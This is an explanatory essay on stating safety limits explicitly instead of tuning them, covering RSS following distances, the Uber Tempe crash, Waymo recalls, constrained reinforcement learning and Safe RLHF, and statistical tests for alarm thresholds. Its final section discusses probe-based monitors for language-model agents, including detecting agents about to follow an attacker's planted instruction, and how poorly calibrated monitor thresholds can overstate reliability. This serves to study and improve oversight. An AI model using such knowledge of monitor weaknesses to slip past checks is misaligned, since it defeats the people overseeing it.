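Researchers have also tried to get the constants from recorded driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones above German motorways. It uses a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s². It sets b_min to 6 m/s² so that the resulting distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

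At 100 km/h the formula gives 48 m, close to the rule of thumb's 50 m. At 200 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German network, the formula gives 127 m and the rule of thumb only 100 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The choice of b_min is reasonable for a study of ordinary traffic. But b_min is meant to represent how hard the rear car will brake, and here its value comes from a driving convention rather than from measurements of real cars' braking.

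*SafeCast* (2025), a program that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, goes further in this direction. It sets the response time on highways at 0.8 seconds and estimates the acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories, so they vary with weather, road and driving style. Its stated aims are to be more realistic and less overcautious. Such estimates are useful for predicting what drivers will do, but using them as safety limits has the same weakness as using the mined 155 mph limit on the transmission model. If drivers in some city follow each other too closely, a rule with constants fitted to their driving will count those distances as safe.

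Recorded traffic also contains little of the hard braking that matters most for b_max, because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. The hardest braking in a recording may be well below what the same cars would do if a child ran into the road, so someone still has to decide how far above the recorded values to set b_max.

### What IEEE 2846 settles

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, addresses this decision. It lists common driving situations and, for each, the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider. For a car following another, the assumption is that the front vehicle brakes no harder than some maximum, which is equivalent to b_max. For a car with traffic both ahead and behind, the developer must also bound the rear driver's response time, acceleration and weakest braking, which are also quantities in the RSS formula.

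The IEEE (2022) overview gives these bounds as symbols without values. They should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition doesn't specify how rare an event must be before a car can ignore it. A companion review of 30 documents lists pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for somebody running. In three seconds the first pedestrian covers 4.5 m and the second 37 m, so a car that allowed for the second speed everywhere would hardly move in a town.

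IEEE found only two assumptions of this kind in regulation at the time. A German rule allows designers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Putting the German figure into the formula lengthens the 39 m gap to 50 m. The 39 m gap also assumes a b_min of 6 m/s², which is above the UN threshold, so the car is relying on an emergency manoeuvre to stay safe.

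IEEE 2846 has since gained an amendment and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate values. IEEE's working group states that perception errors are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the whole system's safety. It is therefore best understood as a checklist that makes developers state their assumptions, such as those about the front car's braking, though the assumptions can still be wrong.

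### When human drivers break the rule

Traffic law is another possible source of limits, but much of it is vague. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calls the German rules "often fuzzy and subject to interpretation" and presents a method for translating them into logic, which it uses to produce a set of rules for dual carriageways. In the same year, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues published a translation of motorway rules into temporal logic, and a translation of intersection rules followed in 2022. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on both translations. Once a rule is written in logic, a program can check recorded traffic against it and report how far real drivers depart from it.

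*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared drivers' following distances with the three-second gap advised in the United States, where its recordings were made. Drivers fell short of this gap by around 10 percent on average, which could come from many small violations or a few large ones. The paper's program ignored lanes and detected any vehicle ahead that was heading in a similar direction, so it may have counted some cars in neighbouring lanes.

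Whether a 10 percent shortfall in following distance is bad driving depends on the limit. At 30 m/s the three-second rule requires 90 m, so a driver who is 10 percent short keeps 81 m. That distance gives a robustness margin of −9 m under the three-second rule and −22 m under the most cautious of the four RSS settings, but it satisfies the two-second rule, the German rule of thumb and the other three RSS settings.

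A limit can be reasonable even if most drivers violate it. A long gap protects against a front car that brakes with full force while the driver behind is slow to respond, and most drivers go for years without meeting that combination. They can follow too closely every day and never find out, much as the alarm team never heard about its misses. To tell a wrong limit from bad driving, researchers would need to know how often drivers at each distance crash, which a violation rate doesn't measure.

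A rule can also be too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their example is a car that changes lanes only when nobody else would need to adjust, which most societies would consider over-cautious. If a formal rule forbids what nearly all careful drivers do, its writers should at least check whether they left out an exception.

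### Uber's one second of suppressed braking

Under RSS, the constants are public before a car drives. Outsiders learned about some of the thresholds in Uber's test cars only after one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes these thresholds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

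Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked up to those limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

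| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44 to 45 mph | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts that she is in the car's path, and suppression begins |
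| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39 mph | Impact |

Uber's engineers had written these numbers down, at least in the software, but none of them gives the distance the car needs to stop, which is what matters to a pedestrian. A safe-distance rule relates the numbers to that distance. The one second of suppression would be part of the response time ρ, and adding one second to ρ raises the shortest of the four RSS distances from 39 m to 82 m. An engineer who had to write that down would have seen how much avoiding false alarms increased the safe distance.

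Parts of the NTSB's evidence count against the claim that a specification would have caught the problem. The design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the engineers who overlooked them in the design could have overlooked them in a specification. Removing the suppression would not have prevented the collision either. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

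The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor, and found separately that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression step while watching for side effects, then removed it. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, so it was able to test the concern behind the threshold. However, the cars in that test drove at up to 25 mph, and the limit at the time of the crash was 45 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, mainly because it identified her correctly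 and predicted her path, which no rule about braking distance would have ensured.

### Waymo's damage score and later recalls

In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the software had given it "a low damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. The report does not define the score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do.

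The blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how such a score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. A constraint such as "never touch a permanent pole, whatever its score", combined with a search for counterexamples that varied the map, the score and the manoeuvre at once, might have found the problem earlier. Waymo's report says the repair included work to make the map meet "Waymo specifications" near poles. If those specifications were already in force, the map violated a written requirement and Waymo lacked a check for it.

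Waymo has filed several recalls since then, and some of them involve the same kind of weighing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The software was designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. When it estimated that the car might be in the way, it prioritised moving on over staying stopped. Both aims had been in the software for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what others would do.

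This is close to the clash between FSM-002 and FSM-003 in the Lockheed Martin autopilot, where two sensible requirements conflicted in the same state. Someone who had written both of Waymo's aims as constraints could have found the conflict without driving a car, though they might not have thought of a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall, so it did not treat common human violations as a sign that the limit was wrong.

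The repair in effect ranks the two constraints, so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. This ranking may not have been enough. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator began examining the repair in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane but only slowed down instead of stopping. A requirement to stop before any such lane is easy to write, and a simulation could check it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is harder to interpret. Over three days in April and May, 13 cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, which Waymo attributes to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance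 of other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. An explicit priority would address only the first cause.

Waymo issued another recall in November 2026, covering more than 4,400 cars, because of problems with closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software, and three more cars in closed lanes a few days later. California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways shortly before the recall (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

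Recalls record only the thresholds that failed, so they can't show how often Waymo's methods work or whether a company using RSS would have had fewer recalls. They do show that faults have returned after repairs. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman questions how the company validates its repairs. According to the June report, the remedy "will enhance" performance around construction zones, but the report gives no acceptable rate of wrong entries into closed lanes. Without such a limit, a regulator can see that a repair has failed when more cars enter closed lanes, but has no stated standard for judging whether it has succeeded.

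## Training under an explicit limit instead of a tuned penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, and the balance between safety and other aims emerges during training. Developers often control this balance by subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, as the ACAS X designers did for near collisions, and adjusting the penalty until the behaviour looks right. They can instead set a limit on unsafe behaviour and let the training procedure find the penalty.

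### The limit that a penalty weight implies

With a penalty, training searches for the policy (the rule that picks the system's actions) that maximises

average reward − w × average cost

The cost is a number that measures unsafe behaviour, such as collisions, and the developer chooses the weight w. With a limit d, training instead tries to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Researchers call this second problem a constrained Markov decision process, because it adds costs and limits to the kind of model behind ACAS X.

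Suppose a robot driving at speed v earns a reward of v and incurs an average collision cost of 0.01v². If the cost has weight w, training maximises v − 0.01wv², which peaks at v = 50/w. The developer tries a few weights and chooses w = 25 because they like how the robot moves. The robot then drives at speed 2, with a collision cost of 0.04. If the people who work around it can accept a cost of at most 0.01, the robot's collision cost is four times the limit. Meeting the limit requires a speed of at most 1, which corresponds to a weight of at least 50.

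The weight of 25 implies a limit of 0.04, much as an alarm threshold of 0.5 implies that misses and false alarms are equally bad. The developer never had to write down 0.04, so nobody could object to it. The implied limit also moves when other settings change. If someone doubles the reward for speed and leaves the weight at 25, the robot drives at speed 4 and its collision cost rises to 0.16. A written limit of 0.01 would not change with the speed reward.

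### How a Lagrange multiplier finds the weight

A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts by itself. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software toolkit, gives the usual rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a rate set by the step size η. In the table, the multiplier starts at the developer's weight of 25, and η = 500.

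| Updates | Multiplier | Speed | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 2.00 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 1.25 | 0.0156 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 1.17 | 0.0136 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 1.02 | 0.0104 |

The robot in this example finds the best speed for each weight immediately, whereas a real system changes its policy only slightly between updates.

The final multiplier also shows how much speed the robot would gain from a looser limit. At λ = 50, the gain is about 50 units of speed per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit from 0.010 to 0.011 would let the robot drive about 0.05 faster. A team can use that figure to discuss whether the limit is worth the lost speed.

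Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54 percent or less, and the other six overshot to 75 percent or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, and the classifier was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment mainly shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a penalty weight.

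Sometimes no weight works. Suppose the robot's reward were v², its cost 0.01v and its top speed 2. Full speed would be the best choice for any weight below 200, and standing still for any weight above 200. Under a cost limit of 0.01 the best speed would be 1, but no weight would produce it. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point with a similar example. There, the basic multiplier rule does not converge either, so they had to damp its updates.

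Their argument about accountability is the most relevant to whether tuning hides problems. Lowering a penalty weight changes the requirement just as raising a limit does, but the change is less visible because it "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of training settings. The argument is sound about what each method leaves on record, but it is not evidence of how often developers relax requirements this way.

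### Direct behaviour specification

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find good penalty weights. They worked with the games company Ubisoft to train characters to move around a virtual world. Each character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a character for every combination.

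| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the limits and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The 343 failures did not mean that the three requirements were incompatible. Roy and colleagues later used multipliers to train a character that met all three, along with limits on speed and on time off the ground. The comparison isn't entirely even, since that character trained for 10 million steps and those in the search trained for 3 million. The search also covered only seven values per weight.

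The method assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 to every other step. The average cost is the share of time spent on that behaviour, so a designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward.

The method met each of the five limits when the researchers applied them one at a time. With all five together, the character stayed within every limit but never learned to reach the goal. Reaching the goal was part of the reward but not one of the constraints. The researchers added a sixth requirement, that the character reach its goal in 99 percent of attempts, and let its multiplier also strengthen the main reward. The character then reached the goal while staying within the limits.

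In a larger world with buildings and mountains, the agent had to succeed in only 80 percent of attempts, but the lava limit was tightened to 0.1 percent. Anyone comparing the two lists of limits can see and question both changes, which would be much harder with two lists of weights.

### What an impossible limit looks like

Suppose the robot in the earlier example tips over at speeds below 1.5. Its collision cost can't fall below 0.0225, so it can't meet a limit of 0.01. Each update then adds at least 6.25 to the multiplier, which passes 600 within 100 updates. A developer using a fixed penalty would find only that weights above 33 no longer slow the robot down, which would not look like a problem without a written limit.

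Roy and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the network that predicts future rewards and costs broke down and the character's performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. This keeps training stable, but the multiplier can no longer grow without limit, so a developer would have to watch instead for a multiplier that stays near 1 while the violation continues.

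Ramirez and colleagues recommend endless growth in a multiplier as a diagnostic, but say only that it "often" means a constraint cannot be satisfied. A multiplier can also become very large when the required behaviour exists but takes a long time to discover. The growth is therefore a warning, and weaker evidence than the proof of conflict that Kind2 gave for the Lockheed Martin autopilot. However, it appears during the first training run, whereas a search over penalty weights can fail hundreds of times without indicating why.

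### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a single reward model on people's comparisons of answers, so one score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the two separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. A multiplier set the weight on cost while they trained the language model.

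The original requirement was a cost of at most 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so training used a limit on the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

Over the three rounds, the share of answers that human reviewers marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. This drop can't be attributed to the limit alone, because the researchers also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers before the second and third rounds. Their comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, gives more direct evidence of the limit's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

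### Average limits and rare disasters

A limit on the average permits occasional very bad results. Eight answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 average −3, so a model could meet the limit in *Safe RLHF* while giving a harmful answer one time in nine. A robot that causes 1 unit of damage once every 100 trips does the same average damage per trip as one that causes 1,000 units once every 100,000 trips.

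Researchers still use averages to label systems as safe. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, calls a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in three of those episodes and 0 in the rest would average 23.4 and pass.

A single multiplier adds to the problem because it applies the same penalty in every state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe situations but still unsafe in hazardous ones.

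Other forms of limit address rare failures more directly. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) require a patient's condition to stay within a safe range throughout treatment, including between check-ups, with probability at least 1 − α. This limits how many patients leave the safe range but not how far they leave it, and someone still has to choose α. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to *Safe RLHF* that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF seeks a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

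Stricter requirements are harder to meet. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims at hard constraints and reports the probability that an episode is safe. With one setting, that probability was 0.99 when a simulated car had to drive in circles, but only 0.66 when it had to reach a goal.

### When the cost itself is wrong

A multiplier enforces the limit on whatever cost it is given. In *Safe RLHF*, a learned model supplies that cost, and in the last round it misclassified about one answer in seven when labeling answers harmful or harmless.

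In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested the same way of learning costs on simulated robots, where they could compare the learned cost with the true one. The robots had to reach a goal, push an object or press buttons without hitting obstacles. Training used only the learned cost, with a limit of 0.

| Task | Learned cost (limit 0) | True cost | True limit |
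|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.12 | 26.97 | 20 |
| Push | 1.62 | 41.85 | 35 |
| Button | −0.51 | 50.78 | 40 |

The learned cost settled close to its limit in each task, while the true cost was 20 to 35 percent too high. To a developer without access to the true cost, the requirement would have seemed almost exactly met.

Li and colleagues explain that comparisons between pairs of runs show which run is worse but not by how much. One collision often leads to more, so a few runs have very high true costs. The learned model's distribution of costs was too symmetrical, so it underestimated the average. Checking whether the model classified runs correctly would not have exposed this underestimate. In the button task, the model was right 82 percent of the time and the researchers' improved model 80 percent, yet the improved model led to a true cost of only 37.51.

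The improved method pushes the learned costs of unsafe runs above a margin δ instead of just above 0. In the goal task, raising δ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the true cost from 27.46 to 18.50, and raising it to 2 lowered the cost to 16.49, but the larger margins also reduced reward somewhat. The method adjusts δ during training by comparing predicted with observed rates of unsafe runs, but someone must still choose its starting value.

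Even an accurate cost covers only the situations in the training data. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it in use, and reply that penalties have the same weakness.

### Violations during and after training

In the earlier table, the robot exceeded its limit after every update shown because the multiplier approached 50 from below. If the multiplier had started at 0, the robot would first have driven at top speed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a multiplier at zero stays there until the average cost exceeds the limit, and that late cost estimates delay the response further. If the step size is too large, the multiplier overshoots and the cost swings above and below the limit. These violations do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot would collide with things.

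*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) took a remedy from control engineering, the PID controller. The basic rule responds to accumulated violations, while a PID controller can also respond to the size of the current violation and to whether the cost is rising. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules in 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks, each with two limits. The table gives the average cost near the end of training for the four navigation tasks.

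| Task | Limit | Basic rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 9.61 | 4.10 |
| Circle | 25 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 10 | 7.78 | 15.56 |
| Button | 25 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 10 | 8.88 | 10.68 |
| Push | 25 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

In the button and push tasks, only the basic rule met the limit of 10 and only the PID rule met the limit of 25, so a researcher who tested just one limit would have picked a different winner depending on the limit. The basic rule's overshoots are all smaller than the variation between its runs, but the PID rule's overshoots in the goal task are far larger. Spoor and colleagues used only one set of PID settings, with the response to rising costs switched off, so better settings might have helped.

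The same limit can also reduce reward much more in one task than in another. Under the basic rule, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the reward in the goal task from 22.83 to 6.62 but barely changed it in the circle task.

Newer methods can follow a limit more closely. *SteinGate* (2026) kept the cost near limits of 10, 25 and 40 on the same goal task, with only marginal violations at 10. But algorithms still fail to meet some limits within the training time available. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands learn to play the piano under limits on motor power of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Both algorithms tested still exceeded the strictest limit at the end of training. One of them played least accurately under the loosest limit, so loosening the limit does not reliably improve performance.

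### Choosing the limit by trial and error

A developer can tune the limit d just as easily as a penalty weight. Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set it arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a system without constraints to find its typical costs, then based their limits on those costs. Li and colleagues matched their limits to the difficulty of each task. When they applied a limit of 20 to every task instead, the reward for a system trained on the true cost fell from 4.77 to 1.81 in the push task and from 8.96 to 2.62 in the button task.

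Setting limits this way is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a limit that every method meets, or none does, does little to distinguish them. As a safety requirement, though, such a limit has the same flaw as the mined limit of 155 mph, which only described what the system could do.

The multiplier also has its own settings, such as its starting value and step size. OmniSafe warns that results are sensitive to these two settings and that users often struggle to find a compromise between reward and safety. Poor settings can still make the system miss the limit, but the developer can detect the failure by comparing the measured cost with d.

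That comparison is most useful when d is in units that people outside the project understand. Anyone can debate whether a character may spend 1 percent of its time in lava. The limit of −3 in *Safe RLHF* is in the cost model's own units, and Dai and colleagues list it among the training settings. A reader cannot tell from it what share of answers may be harmful. The harmful share that human reviewers measured, 2.45 percent, would be easier to debate, but it was a result of the training, not the limit the researchers set.

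## Testing whether an alarm threshold meets a stated error rate

An error rate measured on a sample can differ from the rate in use. An alarm that goes off for 10 percent of harmless requests has a 12 percent chance of staying silent throughout a test of 20 such requests, and its developers might then believe that it never gives false alarms. A requirement can account for chance by adding a confidence level to the limit, as in "at most 5 percent false alarms, with 95 percent confidence". An alarm whose true rate is above 5 percent must then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

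### How many cases the requirement needs

Call the limit α, and suppose the team chose its threshold before looking at the test cases. If the true false-alarm rate were above α, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent harmless cases would be less than (1 − α)^n. For 95 percent confidence this number must be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm among them |
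|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the usual shortcut: if n cases produce no error, the true rate is below roughly 3/n.

These are the smallest possible samples, and they are enough only if the test produces no false alarms. One false alarm raises the number of cases needed for a 5 percent limit from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. An alarm that meets the limit can also fail a small test. If its true false-alarm rate is 2 percent, it has only a 30 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 59 cases, so a team that expects a few false alarms should collect many more cases than the minimum.

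The robot guards described at the start judged 71 harmless instructions. That is too few to show with 95 percent confidence that a guard's false alarm rate is within a 3 percent limit, which takes at least 99 harmless instructions even if the guard flags none of them. At the same confidence level, a guard that flagged 2 of the 71, or 2.8 percent, could have a true rate as high as 8.6 percent.

Testing a limit on misses requires the same numbers of harmful cases, which are usually harder to find. To show that an alarm misses at most 1 percent of harmful requests, a team needs 299 such requests, and the alarm has to catch every one.

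### Learn then Test

The formula applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Developers usually compare many, and the more they try, the likelier it is that a bad one passes by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a procedure that takes this into account:

1. The team chooses the limit α, the acceptable chance δ of approving any threshold that exceeds it, and a list of candidate thresholds.
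2. For each candidate, a program calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is lower.
3. The program applies a stricter standard, or a fixed order of testing, to make up for the number of candidates.
4. The team may use any threshold that passes. If none passes, the procedure returns none.

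When each case is simply right or wrong, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this exact test to decide when a language model should answer a question. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a more general formula for errors that vary in size.

Suppose the team with the harm alarm has 200 harmless requests, a limit of 5 percent and a δ of 0.05.

| Threshold | False alarms in 200 | Measured rate | p-value |
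|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0004 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 2% | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 3% | 0.124 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 9% | over 0.99 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates, so each p-value must be at most 0.01, and only the thresholds 0.50 and 0.20 pass. Fixed-sequence testing takes the candidates in an order chosen before anyone sees the data, compares each p-value with the full δ of 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Testing from 0.50 downward approves three thresholds and stops at the threshold 0.05, so the team can use 0.10. Using the full δ is safe because, as *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains, a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

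The threshold of 0.05 has a measured rate of 3 percent, but an alarm with a true rate of 5 percent would score 3 percent or lower in 12 percent of such tests. A team tuning by eye might well overlook this and choose 0.05 because 3 percent is below the limit. In the last row, this model can't meet both requirements, because the threshold of 0.01 implied by the original costs produces far too many false alarms for the new limit.

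The order of testing can determine whether any threshold passes. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested 59 thresholds for silencing alarms in intensive care. The smallest threshold may silence no alarms, which leaves no decisions to test, so it fails. Testing in sequence from the smallest threshold would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs, and an earlier version that used this order approved no threshold in 45 attempts. A Bonferroni correction yielded an acceptable threshold in 17 of the 18 runs.

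In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), testing policies in a fixed order led to more approvals than Bonferroni, but still few. At the main limit, Bonferroni approved nothing in 300 trials, while two orders fixed in advance approved a policy in 23 and 22 trials, respectively. At a limit of 0.5 percent, no order approved anything.

If no threshold passes the test, the system needs a fallback. *I-CALM* has the model decline every question, which rules out wrong answers but also right ones. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* concerns cutting a model's reasoning short to save computation. Its fallback is to let the reasoning run to the end, which gives up the saving. Both fallbacks meet the error limit. An alarm has no equally good fallback, because one that never goes off has no false alarms but misses every case it should catch.

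### How conformal prediction differs

Conformal prediction is an older and simpler way to set a threshold from data. It usually produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, but it can also limit false alarms. Suppose a team has scores for 19 harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next harmless case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest and triggering the alarm. Nineteen cases are therefore enough for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

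That 5 percent is an average over all the samples of 19 cases that the team might have drawn. There is a 38 percent chance (0.95^19) that the threshold from the team's one sample has a true rate above 5 percent. The team would need 59 cases to reduce that chance to 5 percent, as in the first table. A company that runs one alarm for a year probably cares more about the rate of its own threshold than about the average.

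Angelopoulos and colleagues also note that earlier methods of this kind, including conformal prediction, allowed only one adjustable setting and needed the error to move in one direction as that setting changed. *Learn then Test* has neither restriction and can handle several limits at once, such as limits on false alarms and on misses.

### Alarms for language-model agents

Some alarms for language models use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether good rankings lead to usable alarms.

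A calibration case is "harmless" here if the event the probe predicts did not happen. Gao sorted the scores of the harmless cases and looked for the lowest threshold whose false-alarm rate was below the limit with 95 percent confidence. The next table shows the results for a limit of 10 percent.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Independent harmless cases in calibration | Upper bound on false alarms | False alarms on test data | Events detected |
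|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.94 | 69 | 8.84% | 1.99% | 65% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 372 | 9.87% | 8.72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.80 | 100 | 8.92% | 18.67% | 53% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.87 | 23 | No threshold | – | – |

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 cases, but a 10 percent limit on the false-alarm rate needs 29 and a 5 percent limit needs 59. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never went off. Gao counts this as a refusal, not as a false-alarm rate of zero. A developer tuning by hand could have set the threshold just above the highest of the 23 scores and reported no false alarms, although the true rate could have been as high as 12 percent.

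The harmless rows in the test set came from only 28 task templates. Rows from the same template resemble each other, so they don't count as independent cases. This shortage was easy to overlook because the benchmark's test set alone had 2,237 rows, one for each moment before the agent acted.

This is good evidence that a specification can expose a problem earlier than tuning can. The minimum sample size of 29 depends only on the limit and the confidence level, so anyone who knew the number of templates could have found the shortage before training a probe. Tuning could not have revealed the shortage at any stage, because tuning a threshold does not require a minimum sample size.

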